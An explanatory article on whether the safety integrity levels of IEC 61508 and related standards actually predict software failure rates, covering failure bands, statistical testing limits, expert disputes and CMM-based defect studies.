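# Do safety integrity levels predict failure rates? The evidence behind IEC 61508 and similar standards

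## What does a safety integrity level say?

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people from dangerous machinery and industrial processes. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 1998 and revised it in 2010. Makers of safety equipment follow it directly, and committees have written other standards, based on it or developed alongside it, for process plants, railways, cars, machinery and nuclear power stations. Its central concept is the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4.

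A safety integrity level (SIL) sets two different requirements. It limits how often a safety system may fail, and it specifies how carefully people must develop that system, including its software. The lower the permitted failure rate, the stricter the required development methods.

Until the 1980s, engineers built the logic of safety systems out of electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety engineers doubted that safety systems should use them, according to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. One worry was that a mistake in their software could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it.

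### Faults, failures and safety functions

A safety function is an action that keeps a hazard under control. For example, an ordinary control system keeps the gas pressure in a vessel steady, and a separate trip stands by in case the control system fails to do so. In the trip, a transmitter measures the pressure, a small computer compares the reading with a limit, and a valve cuts off the inflow if the reading is too high. The transmitter, computer and valve together perform one safety function.

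A failure occurs when the running system does not do what it should. If the pressure climbs past the limit and the valve stays open, the failure is dangerous because it can leave the vessel in a hazardous state. If the valve closes unnecessarily, the plant loses production but the vessel is safe. A fault, or defect, is a mistake in the software or its design that can cause wrong behaviour when certain inputs or states occur. One fault may cause many failures or none. For example, a bug in the code that handles a reading of exactly zero does no harm unless a transmitter reads exactly zero.

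Some failures are random. Valves corrode and stick, and although nobody can predict which valve will fail next, engineers with thousands in service can count the failures and estimate a rate. Other failures are systematic and come from a fault in the specification, design or software, so they recur whenever the same conditions trigger them. If a programmer entered the pressure limit in the wrong unit, the trip will fail every time the plant needs it, as will the trip in every other plant that runs the same program. Adding a second identical computer does not help. Hardware can also fail systematically, for example if somebody ordered a valve too small for the flow, but software can fail only this way because it doesn't corrode or wear out. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) traces software failures mainly to mistakes in specification and design.

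A program with the same inputs and the same internal state does the same thing every time, so the probability of a software failure comes from uncertainty about the inputs. Nobody knows exactly which conditions the next emergency will bring, or whether they will trigger a fault. A failure probability for software therefore applies to a program in a particular use, and the same program may have a different one in another plant.

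### The failure bands

IEC 61508 has one scale for safety functions that rarely act and another for those that act often or all the time. The pressure trip is a low-demand function because the plant needs it less than once a year on average. The standard rates such functions by their average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that they do not work when needed. It rates functions needed once a year or more, and those that run continuously as part of normal operation, such as much railway signalling, by their probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH).

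| SIL | PFD, low demand | PFH, high demand or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Each step up divides the permitted failure rate by ten. The PFH figures are much smaller than the PFD figures mostly because they are per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour is roughly 10⁻⁴ per year. A PFD of 10⁻⁴ gives the same yearly rate if there is one demand a year. The two columns therefore roughly agree at one demand a year, which is the boundary between the modes.

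At the strict end, the limit is one dangerous failure in 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because, as Lundteigen reports, they think it unrealistic to build and run a function at that level. Railway signalling, however, depends on many SIL 4 functions because it has few other systems that could reduce the risk.

### A worked example

Suppose that the vessel overpressures once in 10 years, that every overpressure would end in an explosion if nothing intervened, and that the company will tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The trip has to make up the difference:

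PFD ≤ (1/20,000 per year) ÷ (1/10 per year) = 5 × 10⁻⁴

The trip may fail no more than once in 2,000 demands. That lies between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the company needs a SIL 3 function.

Designers could also split the risk reduction between two systems. Lundteigen takes a case with the same factor of 2,000 and shows that a function with a PFD of 10⁻² is enough if it is combined with a different kind of protection that fails no more than one time in 20. A mechanical relief valve could provide this. The two probabilities multiply to 5 × 10⁻⁴, provided that a fault in one system cannot disable the other. The electronic function now needs only SIL 2 (a PFD of exactly 10⁻² is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and cautious engineers usually take the stricter level). The vessel is as dangerous as before, but the level required of the trip's software has dropped by one. A SIL measures how much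 of the risk reduction the designers have assigned to one function, so engineers give SILs to functions and never to whole plants.

If the company keeps the SIL 3 trip, its engineers look up failure rates for the transmitter, the computer and the valve, decide how often to test them, and calculate a PFD. They must also meet rules on spare hardware. On one of the two routes that IEC 61508 offers, each subsystem of a SIL 3 function must keep working after any single fault. The engineers do not look up a failure rate for the software. The rules on development are meant, according to Lundteigen, to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible compared with the SIL requirement, and the PFD does not account for every type of failure.

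The true PFD depends heavily on whether software failures are negligible. If the hardware has exactly the required PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but the software, unknown to everyone, would fail on one demand in a thousand, the true PFD is about 1.5 × 10⁻³. That is a SIL 2 figure, although the calculation on file would still show SIL 3. The company should expect an explosion about once in 6,700 years instead of once in 20,000.

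### What SIL 3 asks of the software's developers

Part 3 of the standard, IEC 61508-3, covers software. Its tables list techniques for developing and checking software and grade each one at each of the four levels. "Highly recommended" (HR) means that developers who leave the technique out must explain why. "Recommended" (R) means that they may substitute something of similar strength without justification. A dash means no recommendation either way, and "not recommended" (NR) means that developers who use the technique should justify it.

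Here are three rows on programming languages, in Lundteigen's adaptation of one such table:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable programming language, with checks on data types and array bounds | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Strongly typed language, which lets the compiler check how the code uses its data | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Systematic or automated checking of the error-prone parts of the language | – | – | HR | HR |

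Only the last row changes, gaining one technique between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Over the whole range from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the maximum permitted failure rate falls a thousandfold.

Other tables differ more from level to level. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a British industry group's guide for assessors, goes through the standard requirement by requirement. For the document that specifies what the software must do, structured language may be enough at SIL 1 and 2. At SIL 3, semi-formal methods (diagrams in a defined notation, such as state diagrams) become highly recommended. So does traceability, the ability to follow each software requirement back to a system requirement and forward again. Formal methods, which write the specification as mathematics, become highly recommended at SIL 4.

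The standard also has an informal scale for how rigorously people apply a technique. At SIL 1 and 2, they may test on judgement, with few or no objective pass criteria. At SIL 3, they should have objective criteria where these are available, such as a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. At SIL 4, they should aim for the highest rigour available, up to formal proof. Assessors must also be more independent at higher levels. An independent person can be enough at SIL 1, but SIL 4 calls for an independent organisation.

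Developers may use alternative techniques if the assessor accepts that they fit the level. Two teams can therefore both meet SIL 3 using different techniques, which makes it harder to compare SIL 3 software with SIL 2 software. The guide's compilers also caution that it does not fully cover SIL 4.

The rules also apply to engineers who configure purchased equipment. ABB, a maker of industrial control systems, sells a safety controller that engineers can program in several languages. Its safety manual, which Lundteigen uses as an example, permits logic diagrams and a restricted text language up to SIL 3, but a language for step-by-step sequences only up to SIL 2.

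### Systematic capability

Strictly speaking, a controller like ABB's can't have a SIL, because it leaves the factory before anybody knows which safety function it will serve. It can instead have a systematic capability (SC), a grade from SC 1 to SC 4 for a single element of a system. An SC 3 controller's defences against systematic faults are suitable for a SIL 3 function, as long as its users follow the manufacturer's instructions.

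The SIL is a requirement that comes from a risk analysis of a particular plant, and it has a failure band. The SC is a rating that an element already has, based on how its makers specified, designed and checked it. It has no failure figure, so engineers can't use it in a PFD calculation. An engineer who finds an SC 3 controller for a SIL 3 trip still doesn't know how often the controller's software fails.

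People still confuse SIL with systematic capability, and the standard's wording adds to the confusion. The columns of its technique tables are labelled by SIL, but IEC (2010), in its summary of Part 3, describes the techniques as "graded against the required systematic capability".

### Levels in aircraft, trains and cars

Other industries have similar schemes. Developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, which gives each piece of software a development assurance level (DAL) from E, the lowest, to A. The level depends on how badly a failure could affect the aircraft, and it determines how many objectives the developers must meet. Habli and colleagues, describing the previous version, DO-178B, say the level also determines how independently the developers must meet them. Software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe is DAL A. Habli and colleagues match this level to a failure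 rate of 10⁻⁹ per flying hour, although DO-178B states that it does not assign a failure rate to any level.

European railways use the term SIL. Their standards are EN 50126 for the overall process, EN 50128 for software and EN 50129 for hardware. Car makers follow ISO 26262, whose automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers determine an ASIL by judging how severe the injuries from a possible malfunction could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how well the driver or others could still avoid the harm.

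### The third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508, which is due to replace the 2010 text, should be available in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The final vote closed on 13 November 2026, and the edition was still in development in early December.

IEC (2026) lists a clarification of the difference between the required SIL and the achieved SC among the significant changes to both Part 1 and Part 3, presumably because readers had been confusing the two. Part 1 also clarifies the scope on artificial intelligence. Part 3 adds requirements for achieving SC 3 and SC 4, for retesting software after a modification, and for the tools that developers use offline. IEC lists no change to the failure bands.

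A clearer distinction between SIL and SC does not explain how the two are connected. Habli and colleagues describe a "large inductive gap" between a failure rate and a well-run development process, because good tools and methods do not necessarily achieve that rate.

For the pressure vessel, the company has a hardware calculation that comes to 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a controller with an SC 3 certificate. It can leave the software out of the sum only if software developed with the SIL 3 techniques fails so rarely that it would add little to the total. This requires that the stricter techniques leave fewer faults in the software, and that fewer faults mean fewer dangerous failures in use. Because the bands are a factor of ten apart, each step up in techniques would also have to make dangerous failures ten times rarer.

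## Why do the standards pair techniques with failure rates?

In principle, engineers could check a program's failure rate without relying on development techniques, by running the finished software under realistic conditions, counting the failures and comparing the result with the band. For a function in continuous use, though, this test would take decades at SIL 1 and tens of thousands of years at SIL 4. The committees that wrote the standards therefore asked for evidence about how the software was developed, and each SIL came to cover both that evidence and a failure rate.

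### How long a test would take

Suppose that a program fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and that earlier failures have no influence on when the next one comes. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). Engineers want to show that λ is below some limit L. A program exactly as bad as L would survive t hours with probability e^(−Lt), and a worse program would have a smaller chance. The engineers therefore choose a time so long that this probability is small, say 5%. If the program runs that long without failing, either its rate is below L or they have seen something that had at most a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. For any confidence C, the failure-free time is

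t = −ln(1 − C) ÷ L

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 95% confidence takes 3/L hours, and 99% confidence takes 4.6/L. The rule for functions that act on demand is nearly the same: about 3/p failure-free demands for a limit of p on the PFD. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, worked out the figures for the upper limit of each band. At 95% confidence they are:

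| SIL | Failure-free demands, low demand | Failure-free hours, continuous | The same in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |

An annex to Part 7 of IEC 61508 has a similar table for existing software with a service history. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces its figures, which are ten times higher at 95% confidence because they match the strict end of each band. Under both tables, the program must not fail at all. If it fails and the developers repair it, they have a new program and must start counting again.

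The targets in the low-demand column are much easier to demonstrate, because a test team can simulate emergencies. The trip on the pressure vessel needs a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which takes about 6,000 failure-free demands to show. The plant would need 60,000 years to produce that many, but a test rig that runs one simulated emergency every ten minutes would need six weeks. If the company wants to show that the software uses no more than a tenth of the permitted PFD, it needs 60,000 demands, or about fourteen months on one rig. This is expensive but possible. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that engineers did something similar for the main protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. That software only had to achieve a PFD of 10⁻³, because a hard-wired system backed it up, and statistical testing eventually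 demonstrated that figure with high confidence.

### Ways round the test

The problem is hardest for aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. If engineers test ten copies, about as many as anybody can afford, the expected wait for the first failure is about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli then looked for faster methods.

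Developers usually repair bugs as they find them, so the program fails less and less often, and a statistical model can extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on about 0.08% after its sixth. A flight-control program that reads its inputs ten times a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the experimental program would reach that figure after 23 fixes. However, even if the model is exactly right, developers couldn't find the bugs fast enough, because the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

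Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and take a majority vote of the three versions' outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same run about three times in 10¹² runs. But the teams may make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more simultaneous failures than independence would produce. So engineers have to measure how often the versions fail together, and for a very reliable system, this measurement takes as long as the original test. If one version fails every 100,000 hours, and two fail together every 10 million hours, a team could watch for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. It might then conclude that the versions fail independently and overstate the system's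 reliability several hundredfold.

Testing can go much faster than real time when a function rarely needs an input. Butler and Finelli's 114,000 years would be 1.14 million with a single copy on test. If the function needs only one input a month, and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, that falls to 16 days. They doubted that real-time systems could benefit much, since slow systems tend to do more computing per input, but computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but add that it is then uncertain whether the test equipment reproduces the real inputs and detects every wrong answer.

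Littlewood and Strigini had already argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a test can do little to convince someone of very high reliability if they were unsure of it beforehand. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person revises an initial degree of belief as evidence comes in. An observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To give even odds on a million hours after testing for only 1,000, the observer must essentially believe in the million hours before the test starts.

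Where could such a belief come from? The obvious candidate is the way the developers worked. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has met its target on every one of n earlier projects. For somebody with no other information, the probability that it will succeed again is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After 20 successes out of 20, there is a 1 in 22 chance that the next project will miss its target. It takes 98 successes in a row to reach a 99% chance that the next one will succeed. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they assume that all projects are alike and that somebody knows each earlier product really met its target. For the strictest targets, finding that out takes a huge amount of operating time. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a good record for a method supports only modest claims, and that most methods had no such record.

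### From labels to numbers

Safety integrity levels originally had no failure rates attached. In the late 1980s the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published guidelines on programmable electronic systems. According to *SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005), HSE introduced a "level of safety integrity" because people thought systematic failures, especially software failures, could not be treated probabilistically. In place of a probability, the level indicated how hard engineers should try to avoid systematic failures and which development methods were suitable.

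*The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems*, by Brazendale (who worked at HSE) and Lloyd, described the plan while HSE was still working on it. In one of its examples, a computer controlled a chemical reactor, and its programmers had been told that if an alarm occurred, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound a warning. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, just after somebody had added a reactant to the batch. It froze the controls, which left the cooling water at a low flow. While the operators were busy with the oil alarm, the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air. No hardware failure rate covers an accident like this, because the computer did what it was programmed to do, and it would have passed a test against the written instructions.

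HSE's existing guidelines had sixteen checklists with over 100 questions about software. The new framework would add a range of integrity levels and, for each level, sets of methods that developers could choose from. Brazendale and Lloyd defined the levels only qualitatively, with a higher level meaning a lower chance that software would cause a failure. They numbered the levels in reverse, with level 1 as the highest. They said much was undecided, including whether there should be three levels or four and how to match a probability of failure with a development method, and they asked readers for comments.

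IEC 61508 set the number of levels at four and attached a failure band to each. It's less clear that anybody established whether the processes required for each level achieve its band. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, a British safety consultant's guide, says that the processes for each SIL came from "value judgements" about what would support a reasonable claim to have met it. In other words, committees of experienced people agreed on what seemed appropriate. Their judgement may well be good, but Redmill reports no measurements behind it, and Bishop saw no technical basis for linking the processes to the failure rates.

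Redmill gives several reasons for including the numbers. They provide a common reference point for different industries, and they are useful for hardware, where engineers can calculate whether a design meets them. For software, the standards included the numbers in the hope that they would become useful later, if testing and measurement improved. Redmill also treats the continuous-mode figures mainly as a way to set how much rigour developers should apply, because nobody can show that a software-based system has met them.

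Other standards made different choices. The British motor industry's 1994 guidelines, which Redmill compares with IEC 61508, based the level on how controllable a car would be after a failure. They paired the levels with phrases such as "extremely improbable" instead of numbers, because nobody could measure such low rates with confidence. Under the British defence standard 00-56 (1996), engineers could not claim that a function's failures were rarer than "remote", even at SIL 4. If the risk required more, they had to add a second function. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s also limited claims, and did not let anyone assume a PFD below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

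### What the standards disclaim

The aviation committee has been the most explicit. In DO-178A (1985), it said that it had looked at methods for estimating the probability of software errors after checking and that none gave results that deserved enough confidence, so the document set no numerical requirement. DO-178B (1992) and DO-178C (2011) kept this position and added a warning, which Daniels and Tudor quote, that safety engineers can't take a failure rate from a software level and use it in the system safety assessment as they would a hardware failure rate.

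In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini criticized the committee's position, paraphrasing it as a demand for a very low failure probability combined with "some other, insufficient method of certification". The committee is honest about what it can't show, but if regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and software can cause such a failure, the software has to be that reliable whether or not anyone writes that requirement down.

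Under the railway standard EN 50126, engineers calculate a rate only for random hardware failures. They deal with systematic failures through the measures that go with the SIL.

IEC 61508 works in a similar way. Ladkin (2015) notes in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that the standard makes no explicit numerical requirement for software, because its numerical requirements apply to whole safety functions. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a later post to a safety engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2020) wrote that the standard "deliberately" ignores probabilities of systematic failure because the subject is controversial. Its committee used systematic capability to avoid that controversy.

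### How engineers come to assume a rate anyway

A disclaimer doesn't help much if the procedure requires engineers to act as though it weren't there. The pressure-vessel calculation left the software out of the sum, which has the same effect as setting its failure probability to zero. The company's only reason for treating that probability as negligible is that the developers followed the SIL 3 techniques.

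Redmill repeats a warning from Hamilton and Rees that this leads to a false argument: because the customer required a SIL 3 system and the supplier followed the SIL 3 process, the supplier has built a SIL 3 system. The supplier may properly say only that it followed the process, as good practice demands, and that an assessor has confirmed this. Redmill also found people making the opposite mistake. They calculated a failure rate from hardware data, called the product "SIL 2", and ignored the process. He mentions suppliers advertising a "SIL 3 pump".

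Experts disagree about what the standards demand. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, wrote that both IEC 61508 and DO-178B require a dangerous failure rate to be demonstrated for the most critical systems. Ten years later, Ladkin and Littlewood called it an "apparent oddity" of IEC 61508 that a safety function has a reliability requirement but nobody has to show that its software meets its share. They think developers should show this routinely, but they knew of very few cases where anyone had. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found it "astonishing" that the people who depend on IEC 61508 had not agreed on what a developer may claim after using the practices for a given SIL.

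The railway standards link techniques to failure rates only loosely. EN 50128 prescribes the same software measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the permitted failure rates differ by a factor of ten. If the measures are only good enough for SIL 3, SIL 4 software may fail up to ten times too often. If they are good enough for SIL 4, the standard is consistent, but SIL 3 developers do more than they need to. The committee may have intended this, since it is the cautious choice. But then the measures have to achieve fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, which would take 34,000 years to test.

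Habli and colleagues explain why following a process, however carefully, doesn't establish a failure rate. They separate two kinds of uncertainty. One is about events, such as which inputs will come next, and a SIL band describes this kind. The other is about knowledge. An assessor doesn't know what faults the program contains, and a good process can make the assessor more confident that there are few. But going from being fairly confident in the process to claiming that the program fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes a separate argument. The standards don't supply one, which leaves an "inductive gap". Habli and colleagues would fill it with a written argument about the product that shows how each test result or proof supports the particular safety function, so that a reviewer can judge whether the evidence is enough. They don't say how to derive a failure rate from such an argument.

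Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that the recommended practices aim to prevent or remove all bugs, or to prove that there are none. If the practices are evidence of anything, it is that the program may be free of faults. A failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour instead describes a program that has faults but rarely meets the conditions that trigger them.

### Should the levels go?

Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, asked the audience at a safety conference to agree that SILs are harmful to safety (*Issues in Safety Assurance*, 2003).

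Thomas argued that even heroic testing is unlikely to show a failure rate better than 10⁻⁴ per hour at 99% confidence. By the formula above, that takes 46,000 hours, or more than five years. The SIL 1 limit is ten times stricter, so nobody can check by testing whether a system meets any of the four levels. Thomas doubted that anybody knew enough about development methods to distinguish levels that differ by a factor of ten. He also objected to giving the same SIL to a trip that people rarely use and often retest, with a PFD of 10⁻⁵, and a function that works constantly and may fail only once in 10⁹ hours.

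Thomas also argued that strong methods are not too expensive for low levels, which would be the only reason to reserve them for high ones. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had said in 1972 that avoiding errors makes software cheaper, because programmers spend so much of their time finding and fixing them, and Thomas pointed to industrial projects that had cut both defects and costs. If he is right, the grading allows developers of SIL 1 software to skip methods that would have saved them money. His evidence was fairly thin, since he referred to examples on a website for SPARK, a programming language designed for proving properties of programs, and SPARK's suppliers had an obvious interest in such results.

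He also thinks impossible targets change how developers behave. Those who can't show they have reached 10⁻⁸ will shift their attention from the product to the paperwork needed to comply with the standard.

Thomas wanted every safety system to have a formal specification and be written in a programming language with a precise mathematical definition. The only acceptable evidence would be an independently reviewed proof or a statistically valid test. The developers and main stakeholders would have to agree explicitly on any exception and on who would be liable for an accident. He would also relax the numerical targets, because most failures don't cause accidents and the existing targets force engineers to claim things they can't support. If early use contradicted an assumption in the safety case, the operator would have to withdraw the system and assess it again.

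Defenders of the levels can reply that a SIL is a way to decide how much care a system deserves, and was never a measurement. A company with a limited budget should spend more of it on the shutdown system of a refinery than on the interlock of a packing machine, and four grades are easier to administer than a separate negotiation for every project. Redmill similarly calls the SIL a tool. He notes that engineers could instead go straight from the required risk reduction to a suitable process, but he doesn't propose abandoning SILs. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) also think it is reasonable in principle for practices to become stricter as the stakes rise, although they find little hard evidence that the practices work. Ladkin (2020) says that the general idea is "sort of right". He would trust code more if its developers had used SPARK and verified compilers properly than if an unknown contractor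 had written it without supervision. He distrusts box-ticking, in which an assessor asks whether the developers used formal methods but not how, or for what purpose.

This is a good defence of having levels, because it assumes only that more care tends to produce fewer dangerous failures. But it doesn't justify the pressure-vessel calculation. Anyone who says that levels only share out effort can't justify setting the software term to zero, which most users of the standard do. Thomas's argument about cost is separate. If the strong methods really are cheaper, sharing out effort by level is a mistake even if nobody infers a failure rate from it.

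### Does software have a failure rate?

Some engineers reject the whole question. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), a discussion on the same mailing list, Nick Tudor told Littlewood that software does not have a "reliability". Daniels and Tudor argued in a 2022 paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional group, that because software doesn't wear out, a mechanical engineer who asks for its reliability can only get the answer one or zero.

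Daniels and Tudor mainly criticise the assumption behind the formula for test time. The version for demands assumes a Bernoulli process, which is a series of trials that each have the same probability of failure, whatever happened in earlier trials. Their examples include software that breaks this rule. One program adds one to a counter each time it runs, and the counter can't go above 65,535, so the program works perfectly 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure, giving its users great confidence in it, and then fail the next day. Daniels and Tudor add that a million copies running for an hour each are not the same as one copy running for a million hours, although the two count the same in the statistics.

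Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples use the model where it doesn't apply. An engineer first has to define what counts as a trial. If the program resets its memory before each demand, as a well-designed reactor shutdown device does, the counter starts at zero every time and the problem disappears. If it doesn't reset, the trials depend on each other, and no statistician would use the model. In the leap-year example, the date is one of the program's inputs, and the test never included a 29 February, which Littlewood and Strigini (2022) call a textbook mistake.

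If one copy of the leap-year program runs for 35,040 hours without failure, the formula gives 95% confidence in a failure rate below about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is correct, since the true rate of one failure every four years is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the program. If a hundred customers run the program over the same four years, they collect 3.5 million failure-free hours, which seems to show a rate below 10⁻⁶, good enough for SIL 2. The true rate is about thirty times higher, and all hundred copies will fail on the same day. Daniels and Tudor are right that this is a trap, and a supplier with a large customer base would fall into it by adding up hours from many copies.

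Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical client who wants to use an existing operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of 100 million failure-free hours, more than enough according to the table. They argue that the calculation is almost certainly invalid, because the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as the inputs in the logs. They don't see how anybody could show this for an operating system, which has an endless variety of inputs and timings. The records must also include every failure, and the engineers must not have overlooked anything in the surroundings that affects the software. In one assessment, the developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

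The disagreement is therefore narrower than it sounds. Both sides accept that a program does the same thing whenever the same conditions recur, that the statistics are valid only under strict conditions, and that no test before service can show a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and his colleagues insist that the conditions that trigger a fault still occur at some frequency. This seems hard to deny, and the frequency is the same whether engineers assign it to the software or to the whole system.

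The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when a test isn't possible. Daniels and Tudor would use formal methods wherever practicable and back them up with testing. They also say that nearly 30 years of service have shown that meeting the objectives of DO-178B and DO-178C is sufficient for certifying aircraft software. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply that this is itself a vague statistical argument. To make it properly, its supporters would have to show that most systems built to DO-178 have achieved a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and that they achieved it because developers followed DO-178. They could then estimate the probability that the next aircraft's software will achieve it too.

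## Do more mature development processes deliver fewer defects?

The pressure-vessel calculation assumes that stricter development leaves fewer faults in software. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly using a different scale, the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) traces the CMM to the US Department of Defense, which wanted a way to judge its software contractors. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the model.

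The model grades how well an organisation defines, measures and controls its development process. At level 1, procedures are ad hoc and vary from project to project. At level 2, projects follow repeatable procedures, but with little training and few written standards. Level 3 adds written standards, compulsory training and peer review, in which colleagues check each other's designs and code. At level 4, managers measure the process and the product and step in when the figures go outside set limits. At level 5, the organisation traces its mistakes to their causes and keeps changing the process to prevent them. CMMI replaced the model in 2002.

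A CMM maturity level describes how an organisation runs its work, whereas IEC 61508's technique tables list methods for a particular piece of software. The CMM also sets no failure rates and doesn't deal with safety. However, companies have counted defects at different maturity levels, so the CMM can be used to test whether higher process levels lead to fewer defects.

### Motorola's projects

*How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) groups 34 projects from Motorola's Government Electronics Division by maturity level. It counts defects per million "assembly-equivalent" lines, a unit that allows for differences between programming languages. The last column below uses the paper's own example, in which one line of source code is worth about five assembly-equivalent lines.

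| CMM level | Projects | Defects per million assembly-equivalent lines | Defects per thousand source lines (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 890 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 411 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 205 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 9 | 126 | 0.6 |

The three level 1 projects had no defect figure. From level 2 to level 5, each step up roughly halved the defects, and level 5 projects had about a seventh as many as level 2 projects. Even if failures fell in proportion to defects, halving them would be much less than the tenfold difference between SIL bands.

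Motorola counted a mistake as a defect only if nobody caught it in the phase where it was made. If designers make 100 mistakes and the design review catches 75, the other 25 become defects. If the review catches 85, the division's minimum target, only 15 do. The defect figure falls by 40%, although the designers made just as many mistakes. Catching mistakes early saves money, but testers might have caught the extra ten later anyway, and the figures don't measure how many defects reached customers.

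The projects also scored their own practices out of ten every quarter, with 7 as the pass mark. Many of the projects were unfinished. The division wanted all new projects to start at level 5, so the level 5 projects may have been the youngest, and their design mistakes would have had the least time to be found. Diaz and Sligo adjusted for the share of the work completed, but that doesn't correct for this delay. Motorola was also running its Six Sigma quality programme and a campaign to shorten development time tenfold, and Diaz and Sligo say that the gains did not come entirely from higher maturity.

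They estimated that on a program of 100,000 source lines, level 5 would save about $611,000 in rework compared with level 2, for $90,000 of process work. The estimate assumes that the process caused the whole difference in defects.

### One contractor over twenty years

Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan (1998), in *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*, had more detailed data on 30 products from one division of an information technology firm, which wrote 3.5 million lines of code for a planning system between 1984 and 1996. They used regression to estimate the effect of maturity while holding other factors constant, including the size and complexity of the product and the ambiguity of its requirements. Defect rates fell as maturity rose, but each further improvement in maturity reduced them by less.

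The journal version, *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000), also associated higher maturity with higher quality, measured as the amount of code per defect found in system and acceptance testing. *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (Agrawal and Chari, 2007) reports the size of this effect as a 1.589% rise in quality for a 1% rise in maturity. If a model of this form treats the level as an ordinary number, moving from level 1 to level 2 multiplies quality by 2^1.589, or about 3, and moving from level 2 to level 3 multiplies it by 1.5^1.589, or about 1.9. The ratio shrinks partly because of the formula, which would produce a shrinking ratio from any data in which maturity helped.

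Harter and colleagues (2000) found that higher maturity took extra development effort but saved more effort by reducing rework. This gives some support to Thomas's argument that strong methods need not cost more.

Fewer defects in testing don't guarantee fewer in use, so Harter and Slaughter (2000), in *Process Maturity and Software Quality*, looked at three stages separately, with 31 to 33 products in each. The association between maturity and quality was very clear in development, weaker in the customer's acceptance tests, and weakest in production, when customers were using the software. If maturity had no direct effect in production, a result at least that strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time. But products that did well in one stage also tended to do well in the next, so maturity may help customers mostly by improving quality in the earlier stages.

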